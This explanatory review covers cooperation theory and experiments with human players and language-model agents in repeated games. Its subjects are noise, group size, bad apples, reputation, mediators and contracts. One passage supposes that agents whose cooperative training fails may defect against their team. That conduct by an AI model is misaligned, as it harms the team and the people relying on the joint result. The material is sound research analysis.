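Each player builds up rewards and penalties over a long block of rounds, based only on audits of that player, and the group settles them in the next block. In a public goods game, the group can't stop an offender from benefiting, but it can let players with better records skip some contributions while the offender keeps contributing. Occasionally a player's total is too extreme to settle this way, and everyone's behaviour in that block has to change. This is more likely to happen to at least one player in a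 larger group, which explains the log(N) factor. The proof requires a separate, independent signal about each player, and Sugaya and Wolitzky do not know whether the result holds without one.

### Punishing the whole group

Collective punishment does much worse, even if the group sees every individual outcome perfectly. The best collective rule is usually a *tail test*, which punishes everyone if the number of successes falls below a threshold. A strict threshold constantly triggers punishment by accident, but with a lenient one, a single player's action rarely affects whether the group is punished.

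The test can deter defection without using up all the gains from cooperation only if the chance that one player's action decides the result is large enough relative to the chance that the group fails. In a large group, this requires a threshold far below the average number of successes, at a distance in standard deviations that grows in proportion to √N. Under a bell curve, the probability of landing *z* standard deviations from the average falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so the chance that one player's action decides the result falls exponentially with N. The punishment must grow just as fast to compensate. Since its size is limited by how much the players value the future, 1/(1 − δ) must grow exponentially too.

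We calculated the effect for a public goods game in which a player who intends to cooperate has a 1% chance of failing to do so. The group permanently stops cooperating when the number of failures in a round reaches a threshold. We set that threshold at the level that requires the least patience from players.

| Players | Failures that end cooperation | Expected length of game needed |
|---|---|---|
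| 100 | 2 | 4.3 rounds |
| 1,000 | 17 | 186 rounds |
| 10,000 | 167 | about 80 billion rounds |

Collective punishment can thus deter defection among a thousand fairly reliable players, although they would reach 17 failures by accident about once in 38 rounds. It does not work among ten thousand players. Fining only the player who failed, at 0.4 per failure, deters defection in a group of any size.

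The theorem covers any equilibrium in which the players' future payoffs move in fixed proportion to one another, including when the group is split into two rival camps and one side's loss is the other's gain. Sugaya and Wolitzky regard it as a formal version of Hume's view that a thousand neighbours can't rely on the threat of abandoning the project. They also prove a converse, that collective punishment works if slips are rare enough and the players' patience grows faster than exponentially with the size of the group. The group can then use a test that it fails only when every player fails.

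### A related limit from privacy research

Pai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a tool from computer science. *Differential privacy* is a standard for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. Under this standard, changing one person's entry can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^α, apart from a small extra amount γ. They treat the players' actions as the database and the signal as the published result. If the signal is differentially private, the other players can hardly detect a defection or make their future behaviour depend on it.

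With payoffs between 0 and 1, they prove that no player in equilibrium could gain more in the current round by deviating than

δ/(1 − δ) × (α + γ)

For example, checking 10 of 1,000 players at random gives α = 0 and γ = 0.01. When δ is 0.9, the bound is 0.09, so the players cannot sustain cooperation if each gives up more than 0.09 per round by cooperating. If each gives up 0.4, δ has to be at least 0.976.

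Many ordinary signals become more private as groups grow. Suppose players see the share of the group that took each action, plus a random error of a fixed size. One player among *n* changes those shares by about 1/*n*, which the error hides when *n* is large. The same happens to firms that see only a market price affected by random changes in demand. For a fixed δ, cooperation therefore disappears in large enough groups.

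This approach works even if players never make mistakes, because the noise can come from the monitoring itself. Its limit also applies in every round, whereas Sugaya and Wolitzky's applies only to the average over the whole game. But Sugaya and Wolitzky's result is stronger for patient players, because their bound grows with the square root of 1/(1 − δ) rather than in direct proportion to it.

Pai and colleagues note that noisy monitoring also rules out bad equilibria that players could sustain only by repeating the game. This helps little in a public goods game, where the remaining equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

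### Players who never cooperate

Better information can solve the problem of accidental defections, but it may not help against players who always defect. Suppose strangers meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma and never learn who their partners are. They can't punish a particular defector, but they can use a *contagion strategy*, in which a player who meets any defector defects against everyone from then on. Defection spreads through the population until it reaches the player who started it, so each player has a reason not to defect first.

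The economist Glenn Ellison showed in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) that such strategies can sustain cooperation without excessive patience and withstand small amounts of noise. But he remarked that they would fail if even one player were "crazy" and always defected. In a population of 1,000, the number of defectors would roughly double each round at first. About a third of the players would still be cooperating after ten rounds, and practically none after 13. Ellison thought the assumption that every player is rational might be very important to the conclusions and, for large populations, "fairly implausible".

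*A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves that no other strategy can avoid this problem in *anonymous* games, where a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many others take each action. Each player may be a bad apple, and nobody knows in advance how many there are.

The proof considers a rational player who imitates a bad apple. If there are *n* real bad apples, everything then happens exactly as if there were *n* + 1. The other players can respond only if they can tell that there is an extra one. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how well they could detect it by comparing the probabilities of each possible number of bad apples with and without the extra one. Detectability is the largest difference this makes to the probability of any event.

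In a large population where each player is independently a bad apple with the same small probability, detectability is about 1/e, or 37%, if the expected number of bad apples is one. For a larger expected number *m*, it is about 1/√(2πm). If the expected number is 100, the actual number will often differ from it by about ten, so one more bad apple is hard to detect.

Imitating bad apples is also profitable. In an anonymous game nobody can single out a defector, so in the prisoner's dilemma a player who defects always earns more than one who cooperates. In equilibrium, rational players must earn almost as much as bad apples, or they would imitate them, and they can earn that much only if they rarely cooperate. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, Sugaya and Wolitzky's upper bound on how often rational players cooperate is six times the detectability.

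| Expected number of bad apples | Detectability | Most that rational players can cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | no limit |
| 10 | 13% | 76% |
| 100 | 4% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 8% |

If each player has a fixed chance of being a bad apple, the expected number of bad apples grows with the population and cooperation vanishes. If the expected number stays the same as the population grows, the limit on cooperation stays the same too. The discount factor does not appear in the bound, so patience makes no difference. Monitoring makes no difference either, because even if everyone sees every action, a group that counts 101 defectors can't tell whether one of them is only pretending to be a bad apple.

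The result depends on uncertainty about the number of bad apples. If everyone knew the number was even, a single player imitating a bad apple would make the apparent number odd and reveal the pretence. Sugaya and Wolitzky call this case artificial, but the same reasoning applies if the players know the exact number.

In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, many firms try to keep prices high by limiting their output. A few firms, the bad apples, don't realise the others are colluding, so they compete. As the number of firms grows, the industry's total profit falls to zero.

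### Rewards, fines and exclusion

If players in the random-pairs game can identify each other, each can play grim trigger separately against every partner, so a bad apple affects only the pairs it belongs to. But two particular players among N meet only about once every N rounds, so with the same payoffs as before, this works only if the game lasts at least N rounds on average. Players need much less patience under contagion, because the expected length of the game only has to be large compared with log(N), but contagion fails if there are bad apples. If players know only what their own partners did, letting them share what they have seen can reduce the patience they need.

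In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) find a general condition under which identification helps. Cooperation can survive if the group can keep defectors' payoffs below the population average. If defectors always do better than average, rational players prefer to imitate them, and cooperation again vanishes in large groups.

This condition distinguishes rewards from fines, even though a reward of 0.5 for contributing and a fine of 0.5 for not contributing create the same difference in payoff. Suppose that 990 players in a public goods game of 1,000 contribute and ten bad apples do not. Contributors get 0.59 each and the bad apples 0.99. The contributors can send each other money as a reward, but every payment one receives comes from another, so their average cannot rise. The bad apples pay no rewards and stay well above the average, so a rational player would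 do better to copy them. But if the group can impose a fine of 0.5 on anyone who does not contribute, the bad apples get 0.49, which is less than the contributors get, and a rational player no longer has a reason to copy them.

Rewards do work if they come from a more reliable source. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider a version with separate *principals*, who pay agents to work. If each principal may be a bad apple who never pays, hardly anyone in a large population pays or works. If the principals are certain to be rational, or if one has enough money to pay everybody, all the rational agents work.

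Excluding defectors works only if exclusion denies them most of the benefits of cooperation. Suppose helping a partner costs 1, gives the partner 3 and gives everyone else in the population an amount *x*. If the others refuse to help a known defector, the defector misses the net gain of 2 that partners each get from helping one another. But the defector receives *x* from every act of help in the population, while a cooperator receives it from every act except their own and their partner's. Compared with a cooperator, the defector therefore gains 2*x* and loses 2. Patient players who see all past actions can sustain cooperation if *x* is below 1. If *x* is above 1, no kind of monitoring allows them to sustain it in a large population.

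In the equilibrium that Sugaya and Wolitzky construct for the favourable case, every rational player does something in the first round that a bad apple would never do, so the others know whom to cooperate with. A rational player who acts like a bad apple loses the benefits of that cooperation.

### How far the theorems apply to AI agents

These theorems assume that players care only about their own payoffs, but developers can train AI agents to care about the team's result. In the public goods game, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.4 and raises the group's total payoff by 1. An agent that gives everyone's payoff equal weight will cooperate even in a single round without monitoring. The theorems don't limit cooperation in a team of such agents, because none of them gains by defecting. If the training fails in a few agents, those agents may defect, which directly harms the joint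 result, but the rest have no reason to imitate them.

This is less reassuring when the agents have different owners. An owner who would profit from defection can instruct an agent to defect or replace it with one that will. The owners are then the real players, and the theorems' assumption of self-interest fits them much better than it does the agents.

The assumption of equilibrium is also more plausible in some settings than in others. Agents may cooperate where the theorems rule it out because neither they nor their owners have noticed that defecting would benefit them. Such cooperation could easily last for one project, but it is less likely to last in a market where owners compare results and copy whatever earns the most.

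Independent noise is a doubtful assumption for copies of one model, which often fail on the same tasks. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend their theorem on information to players in separate groups of *K*, with noise that is independent between groups but not necessarily within them. The limit then depends on KC instead of C. For 1,000 agents built on ten models, with 100 copies of each, the theorem is only as restrictive as it would be for ten independent agents with the same signal. If all the agents share one source of noise, the limit no longer depends on the group's size. This obstacle to cooperation may then be absent, but that doesn't prove that such agents can cooperate. Whether some version of the results holds without independence is an open question.

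Shared faults also change the problem of individual defectors. If a flaw in a model makes either every copy defect or none of them, a lone defector must be an imitator rather than a real copy, which makes imitation easy to detect. But when the flaw does appear, no copies are left to cooperate.

Developers can log everything AI agents do, which helps cooperation more than any other feature of these agents. A complete log of individual actions provides more information as the team grows, which removes the obstacle that slips create for patient players. The log helps only if somebody acts on it, but the result on random auditing suggests that checking a modest share of the entries may be enough. Logging only the team's final output would not be enough, because it does not separate one agent's work from another's.

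Operators can also remove an agent, whereas the models keep every player in the game forever. Removal stops even a bad apple that no fine could deter. The threat of removal deters self-interested owners only if they expect to gain from taking part again. A team that exists for a single task has no future rounds to lose, so its owners need a reputation that carries over between tasks, which requires agents or owners to have lasting identities. If an owner can bring a removed agent back under a new name, the others are again dealing with a stranger, and the results on anonymous games become relevant.

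## Experiments with groups of people

A repeated game often has both cooperative and uncooperative equilibria, so proving that a group can cooperate does not show that it will. To find out whether people do cooperate, experimenters have had them play such games and paid them according to the outcome. In most of these experiments, the players' choices are always carried out correctly, so any failure to cooperate comes from those choices and from what the players expect of each other.

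### Groups that slid to the lowest effort

The lowest-effort game from the first section comes from an experiment in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking, and then learned the lowest choice in their group. Everyone would have earned the most if all had chosen 7. But Crawford reports that 72% of the students reached effort 1 within ten rounds, and that by the tenth round effort 1 was the most common choice in every group.

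Some groups then played a version in which effort cost nothing, so players could not lose by choosing 7. In the first round 84% chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% dropped to 1 within five rounds. The students evidently understood the game and could all make the effort, but they did not trust fifteen others to do the same.

Very little doubt is enough to produce this result, since a player in a group of sixteen needs more than 95% confidence in each of the others. Even when effort was free, only 84% of the students chose 7 at first. That probability would be ample with a single partner, but if fifteen others each chose 7 independently at that rate, they would all do so only 7% of the time.

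Some of the same students later played in pairs with the original payoffs. When the partners stayed together, 90% reached effort 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, efforts showed no clear trend, so small group size alone was not enough to produce high effort. A player in a lasting pair can choose a high effort to encourage the other to follow, but this is pointless when the partner will change in the next round.

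Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) point out that the conclusion about large groups rests on seven independent observations, because members of a group influence each other and so each group counts only once. Crawford still had little doubt that the results would replicate, since other experimenters had found the same pattern in similar games.

In later experiments, van Huyck and his colleagues replaced the minimum with the median. Players in groups of nine earned more when the group's median effort was higher, and less the further their own effort was from it. If five of the nine chose 7, the median was 7 whatever the other four did. With minor exceptions, groups settled within ten rounds at the median of their first round, whether it was high or low. Tolerance for a few low efforts therefore kept groups from sliding to the bottom, but it did not raise them above where they started, because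 a player who chose 7 when the median was 4 earned $0.55 instead of the $1.00 for choosing 4.

### Repeated dilemmas in groups of two to ten

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a larger group may cooperate less because cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, or because players doubt that the others will choose the cooperative equilibrium. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, designed an experiment to isolate the effect of doubt. Each player earned 14 if everyone cooperated and 10 if everyone defected, whatever the group size. The payoffs for defecting alone and cooperating alone were also the same for all group sizes, so cooperation required the same patience in every group.

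In the main version, 72 people each played 21 games in groups of two, three, four, six or nine, with new groups for every game. They could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average. Cooperation fell steadily with group size, from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate, with rates 29 and 45 percentage points higher, respectively, in the last seven games than in the first seven. Groups of four or more did not improve in this way, and their members rarely or never all cooperated at once.

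A simple model shows how doubt could produce this pattern. Suppose each of the other players follows grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. With the experiment's basic payoffs, a player who starts by cooperating gives up as much in the first step as mutual cooperation would gain in each later step, but those gains come only if all *n* − 1 others cooperate too. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if

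p^(n − 1) ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

Martínez-Martínez and Normann treat each tenth of a second as one step, which makes δ about 0.998. A player then needs 0.2% confidence in a single partner, but 12% in each of three partners and 45% in each of eight. People take longer than a tenth of a second to react, so the real figures must be higher. We calculate that with one-second steps they would be 2%, 26% and 60%.

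Another 70 people played a version in which they could choose any level between full cooperation and full defection. This option sharply reduced cooperation, and only a few pairs came close to full cooperation, although Takezawa and Price's model had suggested that partial contributions would make reciprocity easier to establish in large groups. Players could have started low and built up gradually, but too few were willing to raise their contribution first and wait for the others to follow.

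*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021; later published with Marta Boczoń as a coauthor) compared groups of two, four and ten. In its game, a player benefits from the others' cooperation only if all of them cooperate, much as a single firm that undercuts a cartel can take the whole market. In Martínez-Martínez and Normann's game, by contrast, each additional cooperator helps a little. Both experiments still found that doubt about the others made cooperation harder in larger groups.

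Vespa and colleagues also gave some groups an explicit way to coordinate, and the model based on doubt then no longer predicted which equilibrium the players would reach. Martínez-Martínez and Normann interpret this as evidence that communication can overcome the problem. Communication did not change the payoffs, so it must have worked by changing what players expected of each other.

### Why larger groups sometimes cooperate more

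Duffy and Xie (2016), in *Group size and cooperation among strangers*, found the opposite effect of group size when they removed doubt about the other players. Each population had twelve members, and in every round a computer sorted them at random into anonymous groups. At least half of the members were robots, simple computer programs that followed the contagion strategy from the previous section and started afresh in each game. The human players knew this rule. Games lasted four rounds on average, and each session included at least 15 games.

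A player who cooperated earned 1 if the whole group cooperated, and a player who defected always earned a fixed amount more than they would have by cooperating. The table shows how often the human players cooperated.

| Humans and robots in the population | Group size | Bonus for defecting | Cooperation by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 11 | 2 | 0.3 | 69% |
| 1 and 11 | 2 | 0.5 | 36% |
| 1 and 11 | 3 | 0.6 | 44% |
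| 1 and 11 | 6 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 and 11 | 6 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 2 and 10 | 6 | 0.5 | 42% |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 6% and 10% (two sessions) |

When people played with eleven robots, they cooperated more in larger groups because defection spread faster. A player who defects in a group of six turns five robots into defectors at once, and those robots soon turn the rest. In a pair, defecting affects only one robot at first, so the defector can exploit others for longer. In theory, a selfish player should cooperate in pairs if the bonus is at most 0.40, and in groups of six if it is at most 0.65. People's choices broadly followed these limits.

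Cooperation collapsed when people replaced some of the robots, even though the payoffs and group size stayed the same and cooperation was still an equilibrium. With two humans in each population, the outcome depended heavily on which people were playing. In the last three games, both humans always cooperated in three of the nine populations, and both always defected in another three. With six humans, cooperation almost always disappeared after two or three rounds. Duffy and Xie attribute this to uncertainty about the other people, because participants who faced only robots had shown that they understood the incentives.

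The conflict with Martínez-Martínez and Normann's result therefore comes from differences in how players were matched and what they could observe. Where groups change at random, a larger group lets more players see a defection and respond. In Martínez-Martínez and Normann's fixed groups, everyone could already see the share of cooperators at every moment, so a larger group gave each player more people to worry about without making defection easier to detect. Duffy and Xie also cite work by Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari (2009), who found that monitoring could significantly increase cooperation between randomly matched strangers.

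Differences in payoffs explain another set of conflicting results. In experiments by Mark Isaac and colleagues with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100, larger groups contributed at least as large a share of their money to a public good as smaller ones. Each contribution gave every member the same amount regardless of group size, so its total value grew with the group. If one unit gives each member 0.3, it produces 1.2 units in a group of 4 and 12 in a group of 40. Daniele Nosenzo and colleagues found that groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when the return to each member was low, and less when it was high. In Martínez-Martínez and Normann's design, full cooperation is worth the same to each player in a group of any size, so a larger group adds doubt about whether everyone will cooperate without adding a benefit to offset it.

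Targeted sanctions have a similar limit. Duffy and Xie describe another experiment, in which members of groups of four and forty could punish individuals. Punishment worked in the groups of forty if each contribution gave every member as much as it did in the groups of four, but not if the total return stayed the same and each member's share shrank.

### When the computer reverses a choice

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber added accidents to a repeated two-person prisoner's dilemma. A computer reversed each choice with a probability of 1/8, 1/16 or 0, depending on the treatment. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only the other player's final move, so they couldn't tell an accident from a deliberate defection. The 384 participants played games that continued after each round with a probability of 7/8, so the games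 lasted eight rounds on average.

With the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, a player could give up 2 points to give the other player 8. People cooperated 78% of the time without errors and 82% with an error rate of 1/16, but only 59% with an error rate of 1/8. At the higher error rate, Fudenberg and colleagues also tried smaller benefits. Cooperation was between 49% and 61% wherever a cooperative equilibrium existed, and 32% where the benefit was too small for one.

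People responded to the noise mainly by being slower to retaliate. In the noisy games with cooperative equilibria, they cooperated in 63–77% of rounds right after the other player's first defection, compared with 13–42% in comparable games without errors. They were also somewhat more willing to try cooperating again after cooperation had broken down, in 18–33% of rounds compared with 6–28% without errors.

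Few participants used tit for tat or win-stay lose-shift. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before punishing. These strategies use the record of earlier rounds to separate accidents from intent, whereas generous tit for tat forgives at random. If the error rate is 1/8, a player who always means to cooperate has only a 1/64 chance of appearing to defect in both of two given consecutive rounds. But a real defector also escapes punishment at first. In every treatment, a substantial number of people seemed to defect all the time. Cooperative strategies still earned more than uncooperative ones wherever a cooperative equilibrium existed. FORRT's replication database entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one later replication, which succeeded.

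This patience would be harder to apply in a group whose members learn only whether anyone defected. With ten members and an error rate of 1/8, two successive rounds would both contain at least one reversed move 54% of the time, so two bad rounds in a row would not be a reliable sign of bad intent.

### Delegates that cannot correct their course

A slightly wrong plan can also cause accidents. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, studied 115 groups of four people. Each person started with 40 coins, and each group had ten rounds to contribute 80 coins. If a group fell short, there was a 50% chance that its members would lose the coins they had kept.

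In some groups, people chose their own contribution in every round. In the rest, each person programmed an artificial agent to play for them and could not change it during the game. They set the agent's first contribution and how it would respond to the other players' average contribution in the previous round. They could also have it switch to a second set of responses once the group's total reached an amount they chose.

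When players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4 in each round, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target. Only about half of the groups with agents did, although their average total was close to 80. People who played for themselves could add a few coins near the end if the group was short, whereas an agent kept following its program, so the totals of the groups with agents varied much more. If totals are spread evenly around the target, half of the groups will fall short, even if only by a coin or two.

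The groups could have aimed higher to allow for this, but then some contributions would be wasted. In a version where players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 coins per round, groups with agents averaged 92 coins in their first game. The average fell to 80 in a second game, after members had reprogrammed the agents. Success rates in this version did not differ significantly between groups with and without agents.

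Imprecision also makes contributing less worthwhile. If everyone contributes 20 coins and the group succeeds, each member keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each has a 50% chance of keeping 40, which is also worth 20 on average. But if members try to reach the target, contribute 20 each on average and miss it half the time, they can expect to keep only about 15, less than if nobody had contributed.

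After a failed first game, people who used agents increased their contributions in the second, whereas groups that had played for themselves and failed contributed less than those that had succeeded. Between games, people with agents could see how the others had programmed theirs. This may have shown them that a low contribution was a mistake and not an attempt to free-ride, but Terrucha and colleagues did not test that explanation. In an earlier experiment with groups of six and a 90% risk of loss, delegation had helped more, so the effect probably depends on the details of the game.

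### From people to AI agents

In Duffy and Xie's experiment, the other players could know the robots' rule in advance, which is one important way the robots resemble AI agents. That knowledge was enough for people to cooperate 80% of the time in groups of six. A developer might achieve something similar by giving agents reliable information about how their teammates will respond. Terrucha and colleagues' results suggest that agents should also be able to adjust before the work is finished, since good intentions and a sensible initial plan were not enough.

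It is less clear how far the numbers apply to AI agents. The groups in the repeated dilemmas had at most ten members, and the only experiment in which a computer reversed people's moves used pairs, so none of these experiments measured how a large group responds to accidental defections. The stakes were also low. Participants earned an average of about $22 per session in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment and $16 in Duffy and Xie's. People may be more patient with a partner who costs them a few cents than a company would be with an agent that loses a customer's order.

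People may also differ from each other more than copies of one model do. In Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, no strategy accounted for more than 30% of players in any treatment. This variety makes the lowest-effort game hard for large groups. A player who thinks each of fifteen people has an independent 90% chance of making a high effort should expect all fifteen to do so only 21% of the time. If the fifteen were copies that always made the same choice, the figure would be 90%, and all fifteen would choose low effort the other 10% of the time.

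## Experiments with language-model agents playing games

Language models can play the same games as people at far lower cost. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) collected 240,000 decisions for less than $160 in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. But the results can be harder to interpret. Experimenters can usually assume that a person who defects in a simple game has understood it, whereas a model may have misread the instructions or lost track of earlier rounds. Experimenters therefore need a way to tell whether an agent chose to defect or did so by mistake.

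### Estimating how often models slip

Han and colleagues had models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. Their main analysis covers five models, three of which are their makers' small, cheap versions. To estimate a noise rate, they compared each agent's moves with four simple strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat and win-stay lose-shift. For each strategy, they counted the rounds in which the agent's move differed from the one the strategy would have made, given the moves so far. The lowest of the four counts, divided by ten, is the rate at which the agent departed from its nearest strategy.

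| Model | Rounds that depart from the nearest strategy | Cooperation at different payoff scales |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 7% | 27–91% |
| Qwen3 235B | 7% | 40–49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 68–87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 37–45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 21% | 44–68% |

These rates may include deliberate departures from a strategy as well as mistakes. The agents knew that the game would end after ten rounds, so an agent might cooperate for nine rounds and deliberately defect in the last. It would then differ from its nearest strategy in one round, a rate of 10%, without making any mistake. An agent that waits for two defections before retaliating, as many people did in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, can also seem to make mistakes. If the rates measured only mistakes, ten agents would get through a round without one 47% of the time at the lowest rate and 9% at the highest.

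The estimate can also be too low, because picking the best-matching strategy after the game hides some slips. Two agents that tossed a coin in every round would differ from their nearest strategy only about a third of the time. By that measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano were closer to random play than to any of the four strategies. Han and colleagues warn that planning for the last round and sensitivity to the prompt contribute to the rates.

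They measured one kind of sensitivity by multiplying all the penalties in the game by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. Like quoting prices in cents instead of dollars, this changes no incentive, yet it changed how often every model cooperated. Grok cooperated in 27% of rounds at the smallest scale and in 91% when the penalties were twice their original size. This effect is closer to a shared fault than to a random tremble, because it depends on the prompt and would influence every copy that received the same one.

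Simple instructions could also backfire. Qwen cooperated in 7% of rounds when its prompt included the line "You are cooperative" and in 80% when the line was "You are selfish". The prompt described two suspects under interrogation, and Han and colleagues think the model may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the interrogators. If so, the agents followed the instruction as they understood it, and only a clearer prompt would have helped, not incentives or retries.

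How researchers record moves can create a similar confusion. In this experiment, a reply that the software could not interpret after three attempts counted as a defection, so a formatting error would have looked like a choice. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never needed a second attempt. For the other models, the only safeguard was a check that replies counted this way made up no more than 2% of each run.

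In all five models, each move depended more on the model's own previous move than on its partner's. An agent that mostly repeats its own moves is less likely to respond to one accidental defection with prolonged retaliation, but it also does little to deter a partner that keeps defecting.

### Strategies that models write

Han and colleagues also calculated how errors affect the four strategies themselves in a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more. With the original payoffs and no errors, the population consists entirely of defectors about 28% of the time. This share rises to 61% when players make errors 5% of the time, 80% at 10% and 94% at 20%. Without errors, a tit-for-tat player loses to a constant defector only in the first round, but errors let the defector exploit it repeatedly.

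*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested how errors affect strategies written by language models. It used ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models at the time but now far out of date. Each model described strategies in plain language, and ChatGPT-4o turned them into programs. For each style of prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies.

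The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the noisy version, a computer reversed each move with 10% probability. The next table shows the average payoff per round when two cooperative programs played each other.

| Model and prompt | Without noise | With 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, plain description of the game | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| ChatGPT-4o, with self-criticism and a rewrite | 2.99 | 2.61 |
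| ChatGPT-4o, real-world story first | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain description of the game | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with self-criticism and a rewrite | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, real-world story first | 2.64 | 2.51 |

Two programs that tried to cooperate in every round would average 2.89 with this noise, so the reversed moves alone lower the average score by only 0.11. Any further loss comes from how the programs react to them. With the plain description, ChatGPT-4o's programs lost 0.38 in total and Claude's lost 0.92, so reactions account for about 70% of the loss for ChatGPT-4o and almost 90% for Claude. Claude's programs averaged even less than the 2.25 that two tit-for-tat players would average in the long run.

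Claude's programs lost much less to noise when the prompt began with a real-world story, such as a negotiation over trade protocols. Willis and colleagues suggest that the story helped the model recognise that an apparently hostile move might be an accident. But the story also made the programs less cooperative when there was no noise.

This design separates accidents from choices because the programs were fixed and only the computer made errors. The instructions were to write cooperative strategies, so the extra losses reflect a lack of skill at making those strategies tolerate mistakes.

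Noise also helped aggressive strategies survive. Willis and colleagues simulated populations of twelve players of three types, in which more successful types replaced less successful ones until only one remained. If all three types were equally good and started in equal numbers, the aggressive type would take over in one third of runs. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies took over in 13–19% of runs without noise and 16–28% with noise, depending on the prompt. For Claude with self-criticism, the figure rose from 16% to 37%. Each combination had only 100 runs, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

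Willis and colleagues' explanation is that noise can disguise aggression, which weakens the case for retaliating. The aggressive programs still earned no more than the others against any type of opponent, though the gap was generally smaller than without noise.

### Changing the rules of the game

Another way to get agents to cooperate is to make it serve their own interests. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told every agent to maximise its own points and compared four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasons before answering. The models played every possible match-up and made more than 50,000 decisions.

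Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game with three players. The third was a trust game in which one player can invest and the other can share the returns or keep them. In the fourth, the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets a $2 bonus and the other pays a $2 penalty. Each player therefore wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives the price down to $2.

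All the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time when they played a single round with no mechanism. Defecting maximises an agent's own points in these games, so the defections were not a slip or a failure of ability.

Under *repetition*, the same agents keep playing each other, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Under *reputation*, agents change partners every round but see what their new partner did in recent rounds. One version also shows how that partner's earlier partners behaved.

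In *mediation*, agents can let a mediator choose their move according to a rule that everyone knows. For example, the mediator might cooperate for everyone if all the agents delegate to it, and otherwise defect for the ones that delegated. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, an agent never does worse by delegating to this mediator than by defecting on its own, and it does better if the other agent delegates too.

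*Contracts* require agents to make payments that depend on their actions. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 1.5. Each player then does better by cooperating, whether its partner cooperates (2 rather than 1.5) or defects (1.5 rather than 1).

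The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more gradually become more common.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
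| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not measured |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 23% | not measured |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium. The large differences in their results therefore depend on which equilibrium the agents reach and how well they handle each mechanism, as in the experiments with people.

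### Why changing partners hurt cooperation

The agents achieved 59% of the possible gain when they kept the same partner but only 23–32% when partners changed. One reason is that, under reputation, they defected 80–100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. That partner might only have been punishing someone else, and an agent that punishes it then looks like a defector to its own next partner. Defection can then spread much as it does under Ellison's contagion strategy. Tewolde and colleagues also remark that a few uncooperative agents could spoil cooperation for everyone.

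Agents cooperated slightly less when they had the records of earlier partners, although these records should help them distinguish justified punishment from unprovoked defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, although this gives a selfish agent less reason to cooperate. These patterns suggest that the agents had trouble using the information and were not simply calculating that defection would benefit them.

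The agents' stated reasons partly support this. A language model that classified their reasoning found uncertainty about the others' intentions or strategies in 58% of decisions under reputation, more than under any other mechanism. But an agent unsure about its partner may have good reason to defect, so the classification cannot show which defections were mistakes.

### Mediators and contracts

Under mediation and contracts, the agents had to design the rule themselves. Each agent proposed a rule, all of them voted, and only the winning rule took effect. The design stage can therefore tolerate individual failures, since one good proposal can be enough. If three agents each had an independent 80% chance of proposing a workable rule, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time, although the vote would still have to select it.

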